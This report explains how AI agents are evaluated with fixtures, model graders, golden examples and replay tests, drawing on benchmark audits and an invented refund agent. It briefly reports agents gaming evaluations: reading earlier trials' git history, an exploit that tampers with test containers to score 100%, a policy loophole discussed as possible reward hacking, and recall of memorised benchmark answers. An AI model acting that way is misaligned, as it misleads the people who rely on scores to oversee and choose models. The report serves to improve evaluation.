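# Fixture-based and model-based evaluation of AI agents

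## What fixtures and model graders are

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It reads a request, calls a program such as a database query or a payment system, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Evaluating an agent means deciding whether it did the job on each attempt. Developers usually either compare the attempt with a fixture, which is material prepared beforehand (an approved answer, a saved incident, a list of rules), or ask a language model for a verdict. A language model used this way is called a model grader or, in many papers, an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use the verdicts to choose which version of an agent to release, and some let an agent use them to decide which changes to keep when it rewrites its own instructions. A consistent bias in the check therefore does damage well beyond one run.

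### Runs, trajectories and outcomes

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and recommends several per task, because a model's outputs vary between attempts. The trajectory is the full record of a run, made up of messages, tool calls and tool results. For web-browsing agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes the trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, …, oₙ, where each o is a browser state the agent observed, each a is an action, and each r is the agent's stated reason for that action.

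The outcome is the state of the environment after the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeded only if the booking has a row in the database. An end-state check looks for that row, while a check of only the closing message would pass the run even if the row were missing.

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a shop runs a refund agent in its customer chat. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a week. It may refund up to $100, within 30 days of purchase, and only after an identity check. It has tools for looking up an order, verifying a customer and issuing a refund.

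### Fixtures and the oracle problem

A fixture is test material that is set before the run and that the agent cannot change. For agents, it usually takes one of three forms. A golden example pairs an input with a result that people have approved, such as a customer's message about a $40 kettle bought 12 days ago and the refund row that should exist when the conversation ends. A recorded incident is the saved inputs, tool results and actions from a run that went wrong in use, such as one in which the refund agent paid $100 to a stranger who had only typed a customer's name. In a replay test, the shop starts a new version of the agent from the point just before that mistake and watches what it does. A rule table lists conditions that a program can test. For the refund agent, these would include no refund above $100 and no refund call without a successful identity check earlier in the trajectory.

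The part of a test that separates correct from incorrect behavior is called the test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is that a reliable oracle is often hard to get. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and to judge that correct, the tester must know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most programs nobody has worked out the answers in advance. Barr and colleagues describe a person who knows what the program is for as the final source when specifications run out. The refund agent has both kinds of case. A $140 refund breaks the policy, but it is less clear whether the agent should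 refuse a customer on day 31 when the shop's own courier delivered three weeks late. A golden example records one person's answer to that question, and that person may have been careless. For this reason, *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful for making a decision but sometimes wrong.

### Model graders

A model grader reads an output or a whole trajectory and returns a verdict, usually using a rubric, a written list of criteria for passing. It can judge things that no simple program can test, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Grading setups differ in how similar the grader is to the agent.

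The shop could ask the refund agent at the end of a conversation whether it handled the request properly, with all its earlier reasoning still in context. Or the shop could open a new conversation with the same model and paste in only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines this second method as review in a fresh session that contains the work and a standard prompt but none of the history, on the theory that the history anchors the reviewer to decisions already made. Both methods are self-grading, since the same model does the work and grades it.

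The remaining option is to have a different model review the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Song cautions that a reviewer from another developer does not necessarily have different training data or uncorrelated errors. Separating the reviewer from the original work may also help less than expected, since a single review in a fresh session did not significantly beat a single review in the old conversation in these data.

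What the grader reads is a separate decision that is easy to overlook. Some of Song's reviewers received the original request along with the work, and others received only the work. A grader that reads only the refund agent's closing message cannot tell whether the identity check ran, whichever model it uses.

### Three questions inside "fixture or model"

Choosing between fixtures and models involves three decisions: where the test situation comes from, who writes the standard, and who or what applies it.

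Mughal and Bilal's review covers 83 studies in which a language model supplies or determines a test oracle. They similarly distinguish the source of an oracle's authority, which is what one would cite to defend the verdict, from the oracle's form and from the mechanism that computes pass or fail. "LLM as a judge" names only a mechanism. The judge may rely on a written policy, on criteria a person supplied, or only on what it absorbed in training. In 65 of the 83 studies, the model wrote a check that something else applied. In 16 it was the judge, and in two it validated an oracle from elsewhere. So a fixed test run by a program can have a model's guess as its standard, and it will look exactly like a test that encodes the shop's refund policy.

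Mixtures are common in agent evaluation too. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. Human annotators decide in advance how the database should change, and a program checks the result against their answer. In one retail task, the agent succeeds only if its single write to the database returns a particular item from a particular order, refunded to a particular credit card, and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that many trajectories can be correct under this kind of scoring as long as they end in the target state, but that the score does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

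OpenAI has built nearly the reverse, in which a model judges behavior in a recorded situation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a not-yet-released model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, using prompts the researchers had frozen beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the work covered about 1.3 million conversations. The company also extended it to coding agents, starting from 120,000 trajectories of its own employees. Giving the replayed agent live tools would have been difficult and possibly dangerous, so the test situation combined the recording with tool results that another model made up, using the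 original run and a copy of the code repository.

A single run can also face several checks. Anthropic's guide describes a task for a refund agent much like the invented one. A program confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and that the amount was at most $100, while a model grader uses a rubric to check for empathy and a clear explanation. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes a stricter combination for an agent that analyzes property prices. A program checks the numbers, and a model grader reads the trajectory to check that the statistical method was valid, because bad reasoning can still produce a right number. The run fails if either check fails.

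### The positions

Arkeus' *Fixtures Beat Vibes* gives a developer's rule for one self-checking agent. Every recurring check must run against golden examples, replayed incidents, rule tables or known-bad cases. The rule excludes model grading: "Zero free-form LLM self-critique. No LLM grading LLMs." Arkeus argues that a model that gave a flattering or overconfident answer will approve it, because it has the same biases when it reviews the answer. A fixture avoids this because it comes from outside the model. Arkeus also claims that a model's assessment of its own last five responses is "always lower signal than a single fixture test".

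The bias argument is a reasonable objection to self-grading, but it doesn't support the second half of the ban, because nobody can assume without measuring that a grader from another developer has the same leanings. The argument also concerns where the standard comes from, while the ban concerns who applies it. A model grader given the shop's written refund policy applies a standard it did not choose. Arkeus could fairly answer that the model still has to interpret the policy, but the error this introduces would have to be measured. Arkeus offers no measurements to support "always" either. A golden example about a $40 kettle helps check the refund rows but not whether the agent was rude.

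Anthropic gives milder advice. It recommends deterministic graders (programs that give the same verdict every time) where possible, model graders where necessary or where flexibility helps, and people to validate. It lists brittleness as the weakness of code graders, which can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. It warns especially against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find good approaches that the test's designer had not considered. Model graders give varying verdicts and need calibration against human graders. Wattamwar and colleagues give similar advice, with code as the default wherever the outcome is deterministic.

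Others put more weight on what fixed checks miss. Lù and colleagues found that the rule-based scoring in common web-agent benchmarks rejects many runs that experts accepted, and conclude that it underreports success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that the Universal Verifier, a model grader they built at Microsoft Research, agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The conflict with Arkeus is less direct than it seems, because the Universal Verifier is an elaborate separate system that writes a rubric from the task before it looks at the run, which is very different from asking an agent how it thinks it did.

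### Counting a grader's errors

Claims about signal, undercounting and agreement with people all depend on error rates, and a small table can define the usual ones. Suppose the shop's staff read 100 of the refund agent's conversations and decide which went right, and a grader then judges the same 100. The figures are invented.

| | Staff: succeeded | Staff: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 63 | 9 | 72 |
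| **Grader: fail** | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 9 are false passes (failed runs judged successful), and the 7 are false fails (successful runs judged failed). These terms avoid confusion over "false positive" and "false negative". Most papers on model graders call a false pass a "false positive", but software testing sometimes reverses the terms. For example, *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) defines a false negative as a failed test reported as passed.

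Precision is the share of the grader's passes that were correct, here 63 of 72, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the grader passed, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The nine false passes may seem tolerable at 12.5% of all passes, but they are 30% of all failed runs. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never gives a false pass and complete if it never gives a false fail, and they point out that test oracles cannot in general be both.

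Measuring recall requires people to read what the model rejected. Mughal and Bilal used a model to screen 2,245 publications for their review, then had people re-read every record it kept and about a tenth of those it rejected. People agreed with 114 of the 178 records it kept, a precision of 64%. They found one wrongly rejected record in the sample, so recall on the records they re-read was 99.1%. But at the same rate, the 1,860 rejected records that nobody re-read would include about nine more wrongly rejected ones, and recall would be about 92%.

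Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would give. The grader and the staff agree on 63 + 21 = 84 conversations, so observed agreement is 0.84. Now suppose the grader had handed out its 72 passes at random. It would have agreed with the staff on a pass with probability 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.504 and on a fail with probability 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084, which makes 0.588 in all. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the grader actually covers:

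κ = (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.61

A grader that passed every conversation would agree with the staff 70% of the time and have perfect recall, but its kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, which people seldom reach. The two human screeners in Mughal and Bilal's review agreed on 90.4% of their keep-or-discard decisions, for a kappa of 0.79.

Wattamwar and colleagues would trust a model grader only after it reached a kappa of at least 0.6 against human experts on 100 or more labelled examples. The invented grader just meets this standard, even though it passes nine of the thirty conversations the agent got wrong.

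## Building golden examples and end-state checks

A first set of golden examples can be small. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough to see in a small sample. Good sources include bug reports, support tickets, recorded incidents, and whatever the team already tests by hand before each release. Starting late makes the job harder because the team has to work out the intended success criteria from a live system.

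### Writing the tasks

A task is ready when two people who know the domain would independently give the same run the same verdict. Tasks often fail this standard because the check depends on something the agent had no way to know. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. The research organization METR had tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but were graded on whether they exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

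Whoever writes a task should also write a reference solution, a result known to be right, and run the check on it. This shows that the task is possible and that the check accepts at least one good answer. If an agent fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic suspects a flaw in the task before a flaw in the agent.

The set also needs cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it paired questions that need a search, such as the weather, with questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind would have favored a model that searches for everything. Likewise, if every refund example ended in a payment, an agent that paid everyone would get a perfect score.

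Each trial should start from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the saved record of code changes) from earlier trials. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the check. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving a single task. The official tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and the scoring program relied on their output.

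The check should test the end state before the trajectory, so that valid routes the author did not foresee can still pass. This order also puts the stronger evidence first, since the trajectory, as Zhang and colleagues note, is what an agent can most easily fake. Under their rule, a requirement is judged by comparing the environment before and after the run whenever that comparison can settle it, and the trajectory is used only for what the state cannot show.

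### One golden example in full

The invented shop's example starts from a failure in which a customer wanted to return a kettle from an order that also included a toaster, and the agent refunded the whole order.

| Part | Content (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Origin | Live conversation in which the agent refunded $95 instead of $40 |
| Clock | Fixed at 14 March 2026, 10:00 |
| Starting database | Customer Dana Reyes, with postcode and email on file. Order 5512, paid on 2 March 2026 with the card ending 4417: kettle $40, toaster $55. No refunds. |
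| Agent's written policy | Refund at most $100, within 30 days of purchase, after a successful identity check, only for items the customer is returning, to the original card |
| Customer's first message | "The kettle I bought from you leaks. I'd like my money back for it." |
| Facts the customer gives if asked | Name, order number, postcode, email. She is keeping the toaster. |
| Expected end state | Exactly one new refund row: order 5512, kettle, $40.00, card ending 4417. A successful entry for Dana Reyes in the identity-check log, earlier than the refund. No change to customers or orders. |
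| Reference solution | Look up order 5512, verify Dana Reyes by postcode and email, refund $40 for the kettle, tell her |
| Left open | Wording, number of lookups, order of questions |
| Twin case | Same messages, with the clock at 16 April 2026, 45 days after purchase. Expected: no refund row. |

The $95 refund was within the $100 and 30-day limits, so checking only those limits would not have caught the error. The golden example catches it by specifying the expected database row. The shop can also use the database to check one part of the agent's path, whether it verified the customer's identity before issuing the payment, because the verification tool writes to a log. The agent can still verify the customer before or after looking up the order.

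An agent that crashes on the first message would pass the twin case's database check, because it leaves the database exactly as expected. The team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, notes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. So the twin should also require a lookup of order 5512 and a reply to the customer, both of which appear only in the trajectory.

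Zhang and colleagues point out that a refund task may involve unstated duties, such as asking the customer to confirm before the payment and reporting back afterwards. If the shop wants these, it should write them into the policy and add them to the example. Otherwise experts will disagree about whether to fail a run that skips the confirmation.

### Testing the check before using it

The shop can run the check on attempts whose correct verdict it already knows. Zhang and colleagues certify existing benchmarks this way. The official check has to accept the reference solution and give the same verdicts on three repeated runs. For customer-service tasks, they also try an empty run and a copy of an agent's run with its last database change removed. They also delete conditions from the check to see whether a bad attempt then passes. In the kettle example, deleting the identity-log condition should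 let through a run in which the agent paid $40 to an unverified customer. If no attempt in the shop's collection exposes the deletion, the collection is missing a case.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding-agent company Cognition has people test each task's grading by hand. The task's author first looks for false passes by imitating a lazy or adversarial programmer and trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then looks for false fails by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. In the kettle example, a lazy attempt might tell Dana Reyes that the money is on its way without issuing a refund.

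### Correct work that fails

On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% without any change in the model. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to bug fixes and a less constrained scaffold (the program around a model that supplies its tools and runs its loop). According to the leaderboard team, replacing its standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows the same steps. The scaffold therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and the grading corrections account for the other 17 points.

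The scaffold effect varied with the model and the tasks. Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in it than in the standard scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used different tasks and found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's own scaffolds. A golden set should therefore test the agent in the scaffold customers will use.

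The grading errors came from a method that looked reasonable. The benchmark's developers had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When the three runs agreed exactly, the interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Anthropic mentions a case where the grader penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Other tasks had more than one valid reading. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth. Few of these faults were apparent when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored around 20% and seldom got far enough to expose them. Developers should therefore reread the agent's failures whenever it improves.

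On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 acted as an airline's service agent. A customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the expected outcome was a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the model's reasoning, which was that the policy allowed a cabin change on any ticket and a flight change on other classes, so the agent could upgrade the customer first and then change the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. The solution was better for the customer, and Anthropic calls it legitimate, but adds that in other contexts such a move could count as reward hacking, or satisfying a rule or score in a way its makers did not intend. According to the model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behavior stopped when testers added to the policy that it was meant to block every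 path to a modification.

Whether this was a false fail depends on what the airline wanted, which the original policy did not make clear. Two experts could have disagreed, so the task was not ready. The refund agent's limit is similarly ambiguous unless the shop specifies whether the $100 applies to each payment or to each customer, because the agent could pay a $140 claim as two $70 refunds.

SWE-bench provides much more evidence on false fails. Its tasks come from resolved issues, mostly bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the project had already accepted a pull request (a proposed code change) and tests for that change. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. Its patch passes if the tests for the fix now succeed and the older tests still do. Contributors wrote the new tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests often depend on its details.

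For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for underspecified descriptions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. In one task, the issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" option, but the test passes only if the patched code raises a deprecation warning with the exact wording the project's developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

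The 61.1% is better read as the share of tasks that drew at least one serious objection than as the share with wrong tests, because three developers rated each task for severity and OpenAI kept the worst rating. OpenAI says the filter was probably overzealous, but it did remove real faults. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of the same difficulty, which would not have happened if OpenAI had just kept the easy tasks.

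### Wrong work that passes

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for tests that were too weak, whereas OpenAI's screening had concentrated on tests that were too strict. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran these on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed, and reviewed by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

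One of the tasks was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test covered only data with missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two had different lengths. It passed the test but failed when only x had a missing value.

Yu and colleagues also found that the program that reads the test logs misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. Together, the stronger tests and the repaired program exposed 169 wrong passes in SWE-bench Verified and affected 24.4% of its leaderboard entries. The 26 tasks are a minimum, because this method finds a gap only if GPT-4o writes a test for the missing case and some agent has already submitted a patch that fails it.

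These are failures of coverage, which is how much of what matters is tested by the checks. A single task can lack coverage, as with seaborn, or the whole set can, as when the shop has no example with two customers of the same name. Poor coverage is hard to notice because it raises the score. It shows up when someone reads the runs that passed, or when customers complain about behavior that passed every test.

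### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work the description had not asked for. For example, one original pull request had fixed three issues,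 but the task described only one.

OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Flaws on this scale matter little when agents score 40%, but a model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, close to where progress had slowed.

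The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. The issues and their fixes are public, and many model developers train on the repositories they come from. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID, including line numbers.

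Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. Such a test fails a capable model that relies only on the description but passes one that has memorized the answer. Solving a task whose prompt gives too little information is therefore one sign of contamination, as are word-for-word recall and a sharp drop in score on new tasks of the same kind.

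Answers can also leak without any training. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because a demonstration file in the agent's scaffold contained examples from the test set. Agents with internet access can look up solutions, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that gives a zero to runs where this happens. At the shop, the most likely leak is an engineer pasting failed golden examples into the agent's instructions as demonstrations. The agent will then pass those examples, but the shop will learn nothing from the passes. The shop should keep some examples hidden from whoever tunes the agent.

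OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks that found about 30% of them broken. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final judgment flagged 27.4%, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since 80.3% is more than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, models must be passing some broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes would explain part of that, and good guesses or memories of hidden requirements could explain the rest.

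### Saturation and ageing

A set of tests saturates when agents pass nearly all the tests that can be passed, so a better agent no longer gets a clearly higher score. As this happens, scores improve more slowly and different agents' scores move closer together. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not show the model's gains on longer tasks.

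Models' scores can start to bunch together well below 100%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions of the company's coding benchmark. On version 1.1, all six scored between 47.0% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, they scored between 23.9% and 45.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by 4.6 points on the old version and by 21.6 on the new one. A team choosing between those two models on the old scores might reasonably have picked the cheaper one.

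Anthropic moves saturated examples into a regression suite, a set of tests that should pass almost every time, where a drop in the pass rate signals that a change has broken something. The team then needs harder examples to measure improvement and gets them from new failures.

A golden example ages when the world changes and nobody updates the example. The CORE-Bench task that the leaderboard team removed depended on a dataset at a web address that no longer worked. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and covers only the 484 of its 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure. A typical symptom of ageing is that every version of an agent, including those that used to pass, starts failing the same task on the same day.

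Rerunning the reference solution catches a dead link but not a change of policy. Suppose the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 10. The reference solution for the kettle still produces the expected row, so the example appears valid, but an agent that follows the new policy now fails it. Each example therefore needs an owner and a note of the policy version it is based on. After an example is corrected, new scores are not comparable with earlier ones unless the team regrades the old runs.

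### Tests passed and work accepted

Even sound tests cover only what someone thought to test. Open-source projects offer a way to measure what the tests miss, because maintainers decide whether to merge each change (accept it into the main code).

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that 68% as the best achievable result, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

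Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so those were false passes by any definition. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work, so the gap does not measure the best the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR also looked for false fails and found valid patches among the rejects for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are more common among those. Its engineers also asked whether the tests would reject working code, which is a looser standard than a maintainer's approval because maintainers can reject code that works.

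Cognition tried to build maintainers' standards into FrontierCode's checks. Maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They divided its criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less important measures of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Programs check whether the patch touches files it should leave alone and whether the agent's new tests fail on the original, broken code, as they should. A model grades qualities such as readability. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false-pass rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

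In one of their tasks, the agent had to route every warning in a program through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of each long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so an ordinary test of its output passes. But if someone later changes where the function writes, each long warning will be split between two places.

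A maintainer's decision is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. In another study it cites, projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people. METR's maintainers reviewed patches blind, so they could not favor people they knew, but they accepted 68% of the patches that had already been merged, which shows how much the decision still depends on individual judgment. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is a supervisor who reads finished conversations without knowing which version of the agent handled them. Customer ratings would be a poor substitute, because a customer who has just received a $140 refund has little reason to complain, even if the refund was a mistake.

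## Turning recorded runs and incidents into replay tests

Some failures are hard to write as golden examples because they depend on events that the customer's messages don't show. In another invented case, Omar Haddad asks the shop for a refund for a $60 blender. The refund agent looks up order 6120, verifies him and calls the payment tool, which times out. The agent calls the tool again, and it reports success. But the first payment had also gone through, so Omar receives $120. Sending the agent the same messages again probably wouldn't reproduce the mistake, because the payment tool would respond normally. The shop needs a way to reproduce the timeout when it tests a new version of the agent.

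### What to record

A replay harness saves a run and later plays back some or all of it. It can work from outside the agent or from inside its code. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, which routes an agent's network traffic through a proxy and saves every request and response, so the developer does not have to change the agent. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) instead has developers mark each function that calls the model, calls a tool or decides where the run goes next. The harness saves each marked function's input and output, along with the model version and sampling settings.

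A proxy misses anything that never crosses the network, such as a clock reading. Marked functions can cover the clock, but any function a developer forgets to mark runs live during the replay, and the harness gives no warning.

For the blender incident, a usable recording would include the following.

| What to save | Why this incident needs it |
|---|---|
| Model requests and responses | The request contains the instructions, tool descriptions and history the model had when it decided to pay again |
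| Tool calls and results, including errors | The timeout set off the second payment |
| Clock | The 30-day refund window depends on the date |
| Random draws | A randomly generated payment reference can change later results |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and refund policy | The shop has to know what differs between the failed run and a later one |
| The data behind the tools | The payment ledger shows that the first $60 was paid, while the tool result shows only a timeout |

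Yang Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, warns against tidying recordings and asks that saved tool results keep the gaps, conflicts and errors of the real data. Personal data and passwords still have to be removed. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a recorder that strips authorization headers before it saves a session. But removing too much makes replay impossible. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a recorder that, at its lower recording levels, keeps only digests of some tool results. A digest is a short code computed from the data, which is enough to check whether a result has changed but not to play it back.

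Random draws are easy to overlook when replaying a run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, and reran the saved code without a model. Using the documented random seed and time limit, they reproduced the printed outputs, database changes and verdict of only 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, they reproduced 68.

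Most of the difference was in printed details such as the expiry time of a login token. A different expiry time doesn't affect saved code, but it might change what a live model does. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text, the database changes matched in 66 cases and the benchmark's verdicts matched in 70. In the four cases where only the verdicts matched, the database differences included fields for password-reset codes.

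### Matching a request to the recording

During a replay, the harness intercepts each request and chooses a saved response to return. The simplest rule is to return responses in their original order. In Yang Song's example, an agent used to read a customer's submission and then the policy, but a new version reads the policy first. Either order is fine, but the harness returns the submission when the agent asks for the policy, so the test fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's quality.

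Many harnesses therefore compute a key from each request and look for a saved request with the same key. Mudasiru calls this a request-key matching function, K(s). Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, a documentation page for agent software, gives a concrete key for model calls:

K = (model, prompt, provider, temperature, maximum response length)

Bernstein's older key contained only the model and the prompt, so two calls at different temperatures (the setting for how random the output is) would have shared one response. The wider key fixed this, but existing recordings had to be made again. A key that includes too much, such as the time of the request, will never match a recording. Harnesses usually normalize requests before matching them, removing differences that don't matter, such as the order of fields.

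A key also can't separate identical requests. The refund agent made the same $60 payment call twice and got a timeout, then a success. Bernstein handles repeated model calls by returning their responses in recorded order, and the same rule would work for the payment tool. Chronicle uses the function's name and a count, so the second call to a function gets the second saved result. That rule alone would return the old order's answer to a lookup for a different order. SymTrace, the harness in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), checks both the call's position and its normalized content.

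Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 for agrepl over 250 replays of five workloads, and a median reduction of 98.3% in time per step. Replay looks up the replies to outside calls but runs the agent's own program again, although the agrepl project page describes it as "a lookup, not a re-execution". If every reply comes from the recording and the network is closed, the same program should do the same thing. The score of 1.0 is therefore good evidence that the recordings contained what those five workloads needed. It doesn't measure how well replay works with a changed agent, which may send requests that aren't in the recording.

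When a request has no match in the recording, the cautious choice is to stop. SymTrace ends the replay, and NovaFabric exits with an error code so that an automated test cannot count the result as a pass. Other harnesses could call the real tool or have a model invent a response, but either can produce misleading verdicts.

### What three kinds of replay test

In full playback, the harness returns all the old model responses as well as the old tool results. This tests the code around the model, such as the program that reads the model's output and checks permissions, but not a new model or new instructions. If the shop told the refund agent never to pay twice, full playback would still return the old response containing the request for a second payment. Docker's guide shows a loop that runs a hundred versions of an agent against one recorded session without further model costs. If the versions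 differ in their instructions, this loop can't show which are better, because it never runs a model on them.

Fixed-prefix replay plays back the recording up to a chosen point and then lets the new model produce the next step. For the blender incident, the shop would play back everything through the first timeout and check whether the agent's next call is another payment. This tests one decision in a real situation.

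Replaying a run with a fixed prefix also reproduces failures more often than starting over does. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. The same failure recurred in 67.97% of full reruns and 80.78% of replays with a fixed prefix. Results varied even though the model's temperature was zero throughout, a setting meant to remove randomness. Fixing the prefix also makes it easier to tell whether a repair worked, because a success after a full rerun may only mean that the agent took a different route and never reached the difficult step.

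Restored-environment replay rebuilds the database, files and clock as they were at the chosen point. The new run then continues with live or simulated tools, and an end-state check can be applied to the result. Of the three methods, only this one can show whether Omar receives the right amount. It also takes the most setup, since the shop needs a saved copy of its data and a payment tool that moves no real money.

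### When the repaired agent leaves the recording

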